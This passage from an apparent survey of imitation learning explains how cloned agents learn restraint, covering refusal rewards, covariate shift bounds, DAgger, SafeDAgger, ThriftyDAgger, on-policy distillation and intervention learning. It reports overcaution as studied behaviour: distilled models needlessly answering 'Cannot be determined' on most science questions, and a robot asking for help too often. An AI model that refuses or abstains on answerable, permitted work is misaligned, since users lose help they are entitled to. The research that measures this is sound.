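where γ, which they call the courage factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, refusing is worth about 0.10 on a question that the agent gets right 60 percent of the time, and about 0.45 on one that it gets right 5 percent of the time. Refusing has the higher expected reward when *p* is below about a quarter. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it if the agent refuses less often.

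With this reward, the cloned agent gave about as many wrong answers as it did with a fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of correct answers was 4 points higher. Compared with no reward for refusing, wrong answers fell by nearly 16 points and correct answers by only about 2, so most of the added refusals replaced errors. Without cloning, the agent no longer collapsed, and it got 46 percent right and refused 25 percent.

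The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task. The setting of 0.2 was the best of six on the same benchmarks used to report the results, although the neighboring settings did nearly as well. A developer would have to tune it again for other data. Estimating *p* requires an extra run over all the training questions. Before training, the researchers removed questions that the agent always or never got right, so the training set lacked the clearest cases for refusing. Zhang and colleagues warn that tying refusals to past success could make an agent refuse more often on subjects that language models know less about, such as minority cultures.

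## What happens when the clone reaches situations the expert never entered?

A clone's actions affect the situations it faces next. If a driving clone drifts slightly towards the curb, its next camera image shows the road from closer to the curb, a view that the expert's recordings may never have included. Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the expert's data and those the clone meets when it acts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes it as a limitation of every form of behavioral cloning. The survey gives the example of a robot that slightly misaligns a grasp and then sees things that were not in its training data.

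### A careful expert leaves gaps in the data

Restraint makes covariate shift worse because a careful expert leaves few examples of recovering from mistakes. Suppose an administrator always makes a backup before deleting a folder. The log used to train the clone contains thousands of backups, so the clone will usually make one too. But if it ever deletes a folder without a backup, the log has no example of what to do next. The administrator would probably stop, avoid writing anything else to the disk, and tell the folder's owner. The clone is more likely to go on to the next routine job, because that is what followed every deletion in the log.

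A more careful expert gets into trouble less often, and so leaves fewer examples of how to act cautiously once in it. For example, a driver who always keeps a long gap to the car ahead never has to brake from a short one. Needless caution can also put a clone in unfamiliar situations, as it did with the cars that stopped at a light and never restarted.

### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a run

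In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that a clone's loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has *T* steps and the expert completes it at no cost. In any situation from the expert's runs, the clone departs from the expert with probability ε. The clone stays in such situations until its first departure, so the probability that the first departure comes at step *t* is at most ε. After that, the data may be no guide at all. In the worst case the clone pays a cost of 1 at step *t* and at every later step, or *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Adding up the possible times of the first departure gives

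$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the limit is 50.5 out of a possible 100. If the 100 steps did not affect one another, the expected loss would be 1. The sum overstates the loss because it allows for a first departure at every step, even if the clone has already departed. Correcting for this gives 37.2.

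Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as *T*²ε, which is about twice as large. Their ε is the average error over a run, so the errors could all fall on the worst possible step. An average of 0.01 over 100 steps could mean that the clone always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right in situations the expert entered. That first error could still lead to the maximum total loss of 100. This matters for restraint because some decisions, such as whether to ask before starting, come up only once in a run.

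### When a mistake can be undone

The quadratic bound assumes that nothing improves after the first mistake. Often that is too pessimistic, because a driver who drifts towards the curb can steer back. Recoverability, written μ, measures the most that one departure from the expert can cost if the expert acts from then on. In the notation of Foster and colleagues,

$$\mu = \max_{x,\,a,\,h}\; \Big(Q_h(x, \pi_E(x)) - Q_h(x, a)\Big)_+$$

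where *Q* is the expected total reward from step *h* onwards if the agent takes the given action in situation *x* and the expert takes over afterwards. The plus sign means that an action better than the expert's counts as zero. A small μ means that mistakes are easy to undo.

Ross and colleagues prove that if the clone has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its expected loss is at most μ*T*ε. They start with a run in which the clone takes every step, then give the expert the last step, the last two, and so on until the expert takes them all. Each change affects one step, on which the clone and the expert differ with probability ε. A difference adds at most μ to the loss, so *T* changes account for at most μ*T*ε. With μ = 2 and the same numbers as before, the limit falls from 50.5 to 2.

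Recordings of the expert alone can't establish a low error rate in the situations the clone reaches. Interactive methods such as DAgger are meant to achieve a low error rate there by having the expert label those situations.

But if one wrong act is irreversible, μ can be close to *T*. With μ = 100, the interactive bound is 100, which is the entire possible loss, so the guaranteed advantage disappears. Many of the acts that experts avoid are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file or pulling out in front of a cyclist. The guarantee is therefore often weakest where restraint matters most. It is more useful for minor restraint, such as checking a fact before answering, where the user can point out a mistake and the agent can correct it.

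### A better guarantee for the log loss

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that the log loss can avoid it. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *J* is a policy's expected total reward, *R* is the range of total reward a run can have, *n* is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the run does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 runs and δ at 5 percent, the clone loses at most 1.4 percent of *R*, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

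This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, which starts from a fixed error rate per step. The newer proof uses the probability that the clone and the expert would disagree anywhere in a run. That probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. So a clone that would seldom disagree with the expert during the expert's runs also seldom leaves the expert's path in its own. In the example, the chance of a disagreement is at most 1.4 percent per 100-step run, far lower than it would be with an error rate of 1 percent per step.

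Longer runs did not noticeably increase the clone's loss in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but they did in a task where a model had to close brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to longer sequences needing a more complex policy, which makes the expert harder to represent.

One of the guarantee's several conditions is parameter sharing, where the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Almost all current neural networks do this, so the condition is seldom a problem when cloning restraint. Without it, the number of candidate policies grows with the length of the run, and error can again grow with the square of that length.

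The set of candidate policies must also include the expert's. This condition often fails for restraint because the clone can't see the expert's reason for holding back, so the expert's choices can look random. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert actually acts at random and every step carries a reward, the number of runs needed can grow with the square of the run length, even for interactive methods.

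The last condition is that total reward has a limit, *R*. Nearly every task technically meets this condition, but *R* must be large enough to cover the worst outcome. Suppose handling a refund correctly earns a reward of 1 and leaking the customer database earns minus a million. Then *R* is about a million, and losing 1.4 percent of it is as bad as losing the reward for 14,000 correctly handled refunds. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee would be reassuring only with a huge number of recordings.

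### Counting the cost of each label

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, no interactive method can improve on cloning for every set of candidate policies when methods are compared by the number of runs they need. Li and Zhang (2024) point out in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that an expert need not label a whole run. In their method, the clone acts, and the expert says what to do in one situation picked at random from its run. After *N* such labels, the loss is at most about μ*H* log(*B*)/*N*, where *H* is the length of a run and *B* is the number of candidate policies.

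A label given on request usually costs more than one in an ordinary recording, say *C* times as much. For the same money, the bound for cloning is about *RH* log(*B*)/(*CN*), so interaction has the better guarantee when *C* is well below *R*/μ. If *R* is 100 and μ is 2, a requested label is worth buying unless it costs about 50 times as much as a recorded one. If a mistake is irreversible and μ is close to *R*, then *R*/μ is close to 1 and interaction no longer has the better guarantee.

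Li and Zhang tested the method on four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps. On several of them, it matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels. These results don't directly measure restraint, and choosing situations at random is a poor way to find rare decisions. If each run contains one moment when the robot should stop, 1,000 randomly chosen labels will include such a moment about once.

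### How often the expert was in trouble

Interaction may be unnecessary if the expert's recordings already cover enough difficult situations. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* distinguishes three regimes of covariate shift. In the easy regime, the candidate policies include the expert's, and collecting more data is enough. Many standard research benchmarks fall in this regime, and plain cloning did very well on them. A method's success on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it can handle covariate shift.

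In the Goldilocks regime, the clone cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally enters every situation the clone will reach. Let *C* now be the largest ratio, across situations, of how often the clone is in a situation to how often the expert is. The loss from cloning is at most the smaller of μ*TC*ε and *T*²ε. With μ = 2, *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a ratio of 5 gives a limit of 10. A ratio of 100 gives a limit of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

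A careful expert tends to raise the ratio of the time a clone spends in a risky situation to the time the expert spent in it. Suppose a clone spends 5 percent of its time too close to the car ahead. If the driver it learned from did so 1 percent of the time, the ratio is 5, but if the driver did so only 0.01 percent of the time, the ratio is 500. A clone of the more careful driver would probably tailgate less, which would lower the ratio, but it would still have few examples of how to get out of the situation.

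*Feedback in Imitation Learning* proposes running the clone in a simulator to see which situations it reaches and using that information to correct the training on the expert's recordings. This removes the factor *C* without new labels. But if the driver was never too close to another car, the recordings contain nothing to correct with. This is the hard regime, in which the clone cannot match the expert and reaches situations the expert never entered. Avoiding quadratic growth in error there requires an expert who can respond to the situations the clone reaches.

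Even DAgger, which asks the expert about the clone's own runs, may miss the most useful situations. Foster and colleagues constructed a task in which a situation the expert never enters would immediately reveal which of two policies the expert follows. A learner that deliberately enters it can identify the right policy after a few runs, while cloning and DAgger need many more. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it suggests that developers could stage accidents in a simulator and ask the expert what to do, instead of waiting for the clone to cause one.

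### When the clone cannot match the expert

Several results from 2025 and 2026 concern misspecification, in which the policies the clone can learn don't include the expert's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a car that can't recognize the hand gestures a human driver understands and a robot that lacks the sense of touch a person uses to push a peg into a hole. Such a clone has to make some mistakes, and recordings of the expert don't show which ones would be serious, so it has to find out by acting, at least in a simulator.

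To prepare a clone for situations the expert never entered, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use reinforcement learning on a reward inferred from the expert. Existing methods save time by starting practice from situations in the expert's recordings, but the clone may never be able to reach them. The researchers therefore add starting points from other data, such as imperfect runs by the robot itself. They compare the problem to a tightrope that the learner can't walk as well as the expert. Practicing from more starting points could help the clone find a safer route, which the expert had no reason to demonstrate.

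Misspecification also brings back the dependence on the length of the run, *H*. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a policy's distance from the expert as the squared Hellinger distance over entire runs. In the worst case, training with a loss that adds up errors step by step, including the losses used in interactive methods, gives a distance about *H* times that of the best candidate policy. An estimator without this factor exists, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

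Interaction can still help by reducing what the clone needs to represent. Suppose an expert has 50 equally good ways to word a refusal. Ordinary cloning trains the model to match how often the expert uses each one, although the model only needs to represent that refusing is better than paying. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that can query the expert during its own runs only needs to be able to represent the value of each action. This is not enough in general when the learner has only recordings. In their simulated tasks, a method based on this idea beat both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

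Experts also slip, and a clone should ideally copy what they meant to do. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model slips as noise that replaces the expert's action with probability η at each step. A learner with only recordings may need more runs by a factor of (1 − η)^−(*H*+2) to match the same expert without the noise, where *H* is the number of steps in a run. With slips on 5 percent of steps, that factor is about 190 for runs of 100 steps and about 32,000 for runs of 200. One explanation is that, at that rate, only 0.6 percent of 100-step runs contain no slip, so the recordings seldom show the late stages of a run in which everything went well.

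If the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, the number of rounds grows only with the square of *H*, at least when the learner knows how the noise works. On arithmetic and math word problems, this training did far better than cloning when the expert was noisy and about as well when it was not. The result is relevant to an expert who means to check every request but sometimes skips the check. It doesn't cover a mistaken habit, because the learner can't average out an error that the expert makes every time.

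### Why robots have an additional problem

The log-loss guarantee depends on the clone matching the expert's actions exactly with high probability. A language model can output the same word as its expert, but a robot's steering angle will nearly always differ slightly from the expert's, so the guarantee does not apply to steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in stable systems, where small disturbances die out by themselves.

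The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The clone cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in, and the commands that imitate one expert can destabilize the other system. Sending no commands would keep both systems stable but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands produced larger errors at first but did better in the end than every policy learned from the recordings.

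That simulation is a rare case in which holding back works better than imitating, and the result depends on the system being stable. A drone that stops sending commands to its motors will fall. For systems that may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth in the error.

A partial remedy is to have the robot commit to several actions at a time, as many current robot policies do. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case in which the error can grow as 2^*H* over *H* steps for a clone that chooses one action at a time. Committing to *k* actions at a time reduces this to about (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*), if the clone can predict the whole sequence well. For 20 steps and sequences of five, the factor falls from about a million to about 1,300. Acting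 on an observation that is *k* steps old gives the same reduction.

Both changes make the robot respond less to what is happening now. This limits the effect of its own small errors, but it could also delay a necessary stop. A robot that has committed to its next five movements won't react if a hand enters its workspace after the first movement. A separate check that can interrupt the sequence would reduce this risk.

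Better data can help without this drawback. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the severe growth in error if the expert's recordings are spread out enough around the usual path. An operator could move the arm off course in some demonstrations and then correct it, which would also add some examples of caution after something has gone wrong. Seo (2026) shows in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* that the stiffness and damping of a robot's position controller also affect how far errors in its commands spread, so ranking these settings by prediction error on held-out recordings can give the wrong order of failure risk.

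### Rare mistakes with very high costs

Most of these results limit the average loss, which is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose two clones each lose 1.4 percent of the possible reward on average. One does slightly worse than the expert in every run. The other is usually perfect but loses everything in 1.4 percent of runs, so it has a 76 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs. A bound on average loss doesn't distinguish between them.

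Collecting more data of the same kind would lower the limit in the earlier example, but a developer would need about 140 million recorded runs to bring it down to one in a million per run. A real clone may do much better than this limit, but the recordings might not show it. If a situation that calls for restraint arises once in 100,000 runs, there is a 90 percent chance that 10,000 runs contain no example of it. Without an example, a clone that would hold back in that situation fits the recordings no better than one that would not.

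Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, limit the probability of particular events instead of the average loss. They also don't assume that the environment ever restarts. They note that a guarantee for a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash is of little use to an agent that has only one car.

One proposed clone keeps several plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the expert to decide. Suppose one model gives deleting a file a probability of 0.30 and waiting 0.70, while another gives deleting 0.02 and waiting 0.98. The clone deletes with probability 0.02, waits with probability 0.70, and asks with probability 0.28.

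Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the expert acting throughout, its probability is also limited when the clone acts. The clone can ask the expert what to do, and it asks less often as it learns. In a simulated travel agency whose clients left if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes, the clone made about 487 requests to the expert in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 trials. The proof assumes that the expert's policy is among the policies the clone considers and that the expert is always available to answer.

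Some dependence on the expert may be unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score an agent by multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. An agent with a 99 percent chance in each round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable if there were no risk of catastrophe, the agent can approach the mentor's level of safety while asking less and less often.

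*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also do their job well. Its agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. The agent's average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. But the guaranteed average loss falls very slowly when situations can differ in many ways. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving that loss takes about four million times as many steps.

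## Does having the expert label the clone's own situations teach restraint?

An expert who seldom gets into trouble leaves few examples of how to behave in it. DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects such examples by letting the clone act and asking the expert what to do in the situations the clone reaches. The answers can include "stop", "back out" or "ask someone" in situations the expert would never have reached.

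### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues, who introduced DAgger in 2011, describe it as a loop:

1. Train a clone on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the task with mixed control. At each step, the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the clone acts.
3. Record every situation the run enters, whoever was in control, and ask the expert what they would do there.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier ones and retrain the clone.
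5. Repeat from step 2 with a smaller β. At the end, keep the version that does best in validation.

In symbols, round *i* uses the policy and the update

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi_E + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i, \qquad D \leftarrow D \cup \{(x, \pi_E(x)) : x \text{ reached by } \pi_i\}$$

where *D* is the training set. Keeping the old labels is important because an improving clone gets into less trouble, so the later rounds alone would contain few examples of it.

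The simplest version sets β to 0 after the first round. Keeping the expert partly in control for longer can help, because a poor clone spends much of its time in situations that a better one would never enter. In a Super Mario game with stages about 4,250 long, halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 for the simplest version.

In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The plain clone often got stuck against an obstacle, and more recordings of the expert did not help. The DAgger clone also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert's labels for that situation taught it to get free. In a racing game with a human expert, the DAgger clone stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

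Neither game tested restraint. Mario's score was the distance traveled, and the kart moved at a fixed speed, so the clone driving it could not brake.

### Two rounds with a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital robot learns from an operator who avoids a corridor that carts often block. The recordings contain no image of a blocked corridor. In the first round, the clone makes 100 deliveries and turns into that corridor on six of them. Each time, it meets a cart and pushes against it for ten seconds, because nearly every corridor image it learned from was labeled "forward".

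The operator reviews the six runs and labels the corridor entrance "go past" and the view of the cart "stop and wait". At ten labels a second, this adds 600 examples of waiting. After retraining, the clone turns into the corridor less often and stops when it meets a cart.

In the second round, the clone enters the corridor twice and waits in front of a cart that nobody moves. This situation is new too, because the first clone never waited. The operator labels the first 30 seconds of each run "wait" and the last 10 "back out", which adds 600 labels for waiting and 200 for backing out.

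If the clone sees only the current image, all 1,400 of these situations look alike, and it assigns a probability of one seventh to backing out. A clone that takes the most likely action will wait until someone rescues it. One that samples its action from these probabilities ten times a second will back out after 0.7 seconds on average. Letting the clone see how long it has waited could fix this, but more labels won't.

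The labels also depend on what the operator knows and what the robot can do. If the operator knows the cleaning schedule, the labels at the entrance will vary for reasons the clone can't see, so DAgger doesn't close that imitation gap. And the operator can label a situation "ask a nurse" only if the robot has some way to ask.

### The trouble comes before the label

In this example, the robot hit six carts before it received its first label for stopping. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, object that DAgger makes a real robot go through many such failures, some potentially catastrophic. Rare situations make this worse. If the clone enters a dangerous situation once in 1,000 deliveries, collecting 20 examples takes about 20,000 deliveries and 20 dangerous incidents. A simulator avoids the harm, but it covers only the dangers its designers thought to include.

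People may also label a situation differently from how they would act in it. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) notes that people drive poorly when the car doesn't respond to them, as when they label a drive the clone controls. Ablett and colleagues add that someone labeling a recording can't tell whether a movement is the right size. They also report that earlier work found policies trained on such labels to be unstable.

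"Stop" should be easier to label than a steering angle because the reviewer doesn't have to estimate an amount, but they still have to judge when to stop. A reviewer who has just watched the robot hit a cart might put the "stop" label earlier than they would have stopped while driving. They also don't have to deal with the late delivery that stopping might cause. Both effects could make the clone more cautious than its expert. They matter less when the expert is a language model, which can produce its action in the same way whether or not anyone carries it out.

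In some situations the expert has no useful label to give, such as after the robot has rolled off a loading dock. DAgger also records the moment before the fall, when "stop" would have worked, but that label helps only if the clone can see the edge in time. The bounds based on recoverability suggest that labels from the clone's own runs are most valuable when mistakes are easy to undo.

### Choosing which situations to label

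In ordinary DAgger, the expert labels every situation, which is a lot of work if the expert is a person. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the clone's action will differ too much from the expert's. When it predicts a large difference, the expert takes control, and only those situations enter the new training data. The handover also reduces the risk of a crash while the car collects data.

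In a racing simulator, with a program as the expert, a clone trained with SafeDAgger drove the test tracks perfectly after three rounds. It also improved faster than a clone trained with ordinary DAgger on the same number of new examples.

However, their measure of difference covers only steering, even though the clone also controls the brake. Steering runs from −1 to 1, and a squared difference above 0.0025 counts as unsafe, so being off by 0.06 is enough to call in the expert. But if the clone drives straight at a stopped car and the expert would brake without turning, the measured difference is zero. The test can therefore miss the situations in which the expert shows restraint.

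This probably did less harm in the experiment than it might have. The situations marked unsafe tended to contain other cars or sharp curves, so some braking labels would have entered the data anyway. Zhang and Cho note that developers can choose a different measure. To teach restraint, the measure should count any disagreement about whether to stop.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that disagreement is a poor measure of danger in general. A large difference is harmless while a robot's gripper moves through empty space, but a small one matters when the robot brings a fork to someone's mouth. Their method uses two other tests:

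- **Novelty.** Several versions of the clone, trained on different samples of the data, each propose an action. The more their proposals vary, the less familiar the situation is.
- **Risk.** A separate network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from here, with later success counting for less. Risk is one minus that estimate.

If either value is above its threshold, a person takes over, and the person's actions become training data. The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. They gave the plain clone extra demonstrations to match the help the other methods received.

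| Method | Successes alone | Successes when a person could help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| Person decides when to take over | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Asking for help is a form of restraint, but here it comes from thresholds outside the clone, which has no "ask" action. The robot also seems to have asked too often, averaging 1.35 requests per successful run although it could complete 73 percent of runs alone. Still, in a separate study with ten people who each supervised three robots, ThriftyDAgger interrupted them less often and completed more of the tasks than the other methods did.

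The thresholds come from a budget. With a budget of 1 percent, each test flags situations that score higher than 99 percent of those already visited. A robot carrying towels and one carrying glasses could therefore ask for help equally often, although a mistake with the glasses would do more damage. The risk test also checks only for failure to reach the goal, so it would not flag a path that gets the ring onto the peg but scratches the table.

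### Coding agents and their own wrong turns

Two recent studies apply the same idea to language-model agents that repair software. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the clone start a repair and switched to an expert model after a random number of turns, up to 30. They trained the clone only on the expert's turns from runs whose final code passed the tests. They also removed runs in which the agent kept repeating itself.

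The larger experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert and tested a 32-billion-parameter clone on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. After training on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary expert runs, the clone resolved 39 percent of the issues, 23 more issues than after training on 2,000 ordinary runs. With the best mix, it resolved 40 percent. When the researchers also trained it on its own turns, it resolved only 31.8 percent, barely above the 31.2 percent it had started from.

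This design leaves out some situations that matter for restraint. If the clone submits its work before the switch, the researchers discard the run, so a clone that submits too early never learns what the expert would have done instead. If the clone does damage that the expert can't repair, the code fails the tests and the researchers discard that run too. The expert also isn't told that another model took the earlier turns, so it has no reason to stop and ask about them, as a programmer might after inheriting a colleague's half-finished change.

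Li and colleagues follow DAgger more closely. A 30-billion-parameter expert labels every turn with the action it would take, even when the clone's action is the one carried out. If the clone submits too early, the data can therefore include a label showing that the expert would have run the tests first. The expert takes every turn in the first round, 80 percent in the second, and 60 percent in the remaining three. The clone rarely acts alone for long enough to get far into trouble, because even in the last three rounds the chance that it takes any given five turns in a row is about 1 percent.

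The strongest baseline was on-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger. On 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues, the method beat it by 3.9 percentage points (about 18 issues) for a 4-billion-parameter clone and 3.6 points (about 17 issues) for an 8-billion-parameter one. The table shows results for the smaller clone. The last column is the share of issues with a submitted patch (a proposed change to the code) minus the share resolved.

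| Training | Resolved | Submitted a patch | Submitted a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.2% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 97.6% | 74.7% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 98.5% | 75.1% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 97.9% | 70.6% |

All three kinds of training made the model submit far more wrong patches. This doesn't mean that it lost restraint, because when the original model failed to submit, it was mostly because it ran out of turns or room in its context, not because it judged its own repair to be bad. But the benchmark gives no credit for reporting that a repair isn't ready, and Li and colleagues drop training runs that end without a valid patch. The agent's instructions include a rule of restraint, which is to answer a question about the cause of a problem without trying to fix it. The filter would remove a training run that obeyed this rule,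 because the run would end without a patch.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for each next token, based on what the student has written. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) set out the method. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions that a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is more like having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves.

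A common choice is to minimize the reverse KL divergence, which at each token is

$$\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_E(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₍<t₎ the student's text so far, and π_E the teacher. Suppose a student has noted that a problem lacks a price. It gives a probability of 0.9 to making one up and 0.1 to declining, while the teacher gives 0.2 and 0.8. Treating each choice as a single token, the loss is 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, and it falls to zero when the two agree. If DAgger drew a single action from the same teacher, one label in five would tell the student to make up the price.

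Unlike DAgger, the method needs the teacher's probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide. The student also chooses every action, so a weak one can spend much of its early training on attempts that were already failing.

### Which studies measured abstention

The robot and coding studies counted successes, collisions, requests for help and resolved issues. None of them tested whether the clone held back in the right situations. Two studies of on-policy distillation measured abstention, but only in question answering.

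In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on a task that includes questions it should decline. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 55.7 percent to between 63.1 and 69.9 percent, depending on the divergence measure. The teacher's rate was 62.3 percent, so copying the teacher doesn't fully explain the gain. A Llama student's rate rose from 46.2 percent to about 70 percent, close to its teacher's. The Qwen3 student's share of exactly correct answers also rose, so it didn't simply learn to decline everything.

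Their main results don't give a separate rate for needless abstention, which can be very high after distillation. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) reports that small distilled models with refusals added to their training data chose "Cannot be determined" on 63 to 95 percent of science questions, compared with 14 percent for the reference model. The distilled models had learned to choose that option whenever it was available. That training did not use the models' own situations, but labels from a clone's own runs could teach a similar shortcut if every "stop" label came from the same corridor.

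Li and Gu did report needless abstentions, which stayed low when they trained a model on a single phone-call problem with a missing rate. They also tested whether disagreement between student and teacher identifies useful training problems, much as SafeDAgger uses it to choose situations. Training on either of the two problems with the most disagreement gave an average accuracy of 83.2 percent. The two with the least gave 67.5 percent, hardly better than no training. But the phone-call problem gave 86.6 percent, even though it ranked only 541st of 599 for disagreement. Disagreement can help exclude useless problems, but it doesn't reliably find the best one.

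Neither study compared its method with cloning the same teacher's finished answers, so neither shows that using the student's own situations improved abstention. Training on the student's own text worked better than training on fixed text in one experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, but the measure was correct answers to math problems, not abstention. A fair comparison for restraint would have the expert label situations from its own runs for one clone and the same number from the clone's runs for another, then test both clones on matched pairs like those in AgentAbstain.

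## What can a clone learn from when the expert steps in and when they stay out?

In DAgger, the expert says what to do in every situation the clone reaches. With many robots and cars, a person instead watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The clone can learn from the person's actions, as it would from an ordinary recording, and also from the timing of the takeover.

Suppose a hospital robot drives towards a parked cart until its operator takes the controls, backs up and steers around it. The operator's actions show how to get away from a cart. The timing of the takeover suggests that the robot should already have slowed down or stopped. The operator didn't step in while the robot drove down the corridor, so its driving there was presumably acceptable, even if the operator would have chosen another route.

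### Training on the takeover alone

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) train the clone only on the person's actions. The person takes over when the clone enters a situation they judge unsafe, steers back to safety, and returns control. Because the person is driving when their actions are recorded, the method avoids the poor labels people give when the car doesn't respond to them.

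Kelly and colleagues trained clones to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road, starting from 10,000 recorded actions and adding at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. They then tested the clones in a real car with simulated obstacles. The plain clone collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger clone collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger clone did neither. The test was small, with five obstacle layouts, and they treat it only as a reason for more testing.

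HG-DAgger also used the timing of takeovers to find out when the clone was unreliable. It measured the clone's doubt by how much several versions of the clone disagreed, much as ThriftyDAgger measures novelty. It recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the finished clone had about 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. But the threshold was not part of the policy, so the clone did not slow down when its doubt was high.

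### Learning to avoid the takeover

Training on takeovers alone can teach a clone to recover from mistakes without teaching it to avoid them. Suppose a robot can turn left into a narrow passage or right into an open corridor. Whenever it turns left, the expert takes over and backs it out. The takeover data show how to back out, but they contain no expert action for the junction because the robot was in control there. A clone that always turns left and then backs out exactly as the expert did makes no errors on these data.

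Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, give a similar example and propose a method that also uses the timing. It sorts pairs of situation *x* and action *a* into three groups. *G* contains what the robot did while the expert stayed out, *B* contains what it did shortly before a takeover, and *I* contains what the expert did during one. The method learns a score *S*, where lower is better, under three constraints:

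$$\begin{aligned} S(x,a) &\le 0 && \text{for } (x,a) \in G \\ S(x,a) &> 0 && \text{for } (x,a) \in B \\ S(x,a) &< S(x,a') && \text{for } (x,a) \in I \text{ and every other action } a' \end{aligned}$$

The robot then takes the action with the lowest score. The third constraint serves the same purpose as cloning the takeovers, while the first two come entirely from when the expert steps in and when they stay out. In the example, turning left scores above zero and turning right scores below zero, so the robot learns to turn right.

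Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a model car, one tenth of full size, that had to take a sharp right turn.

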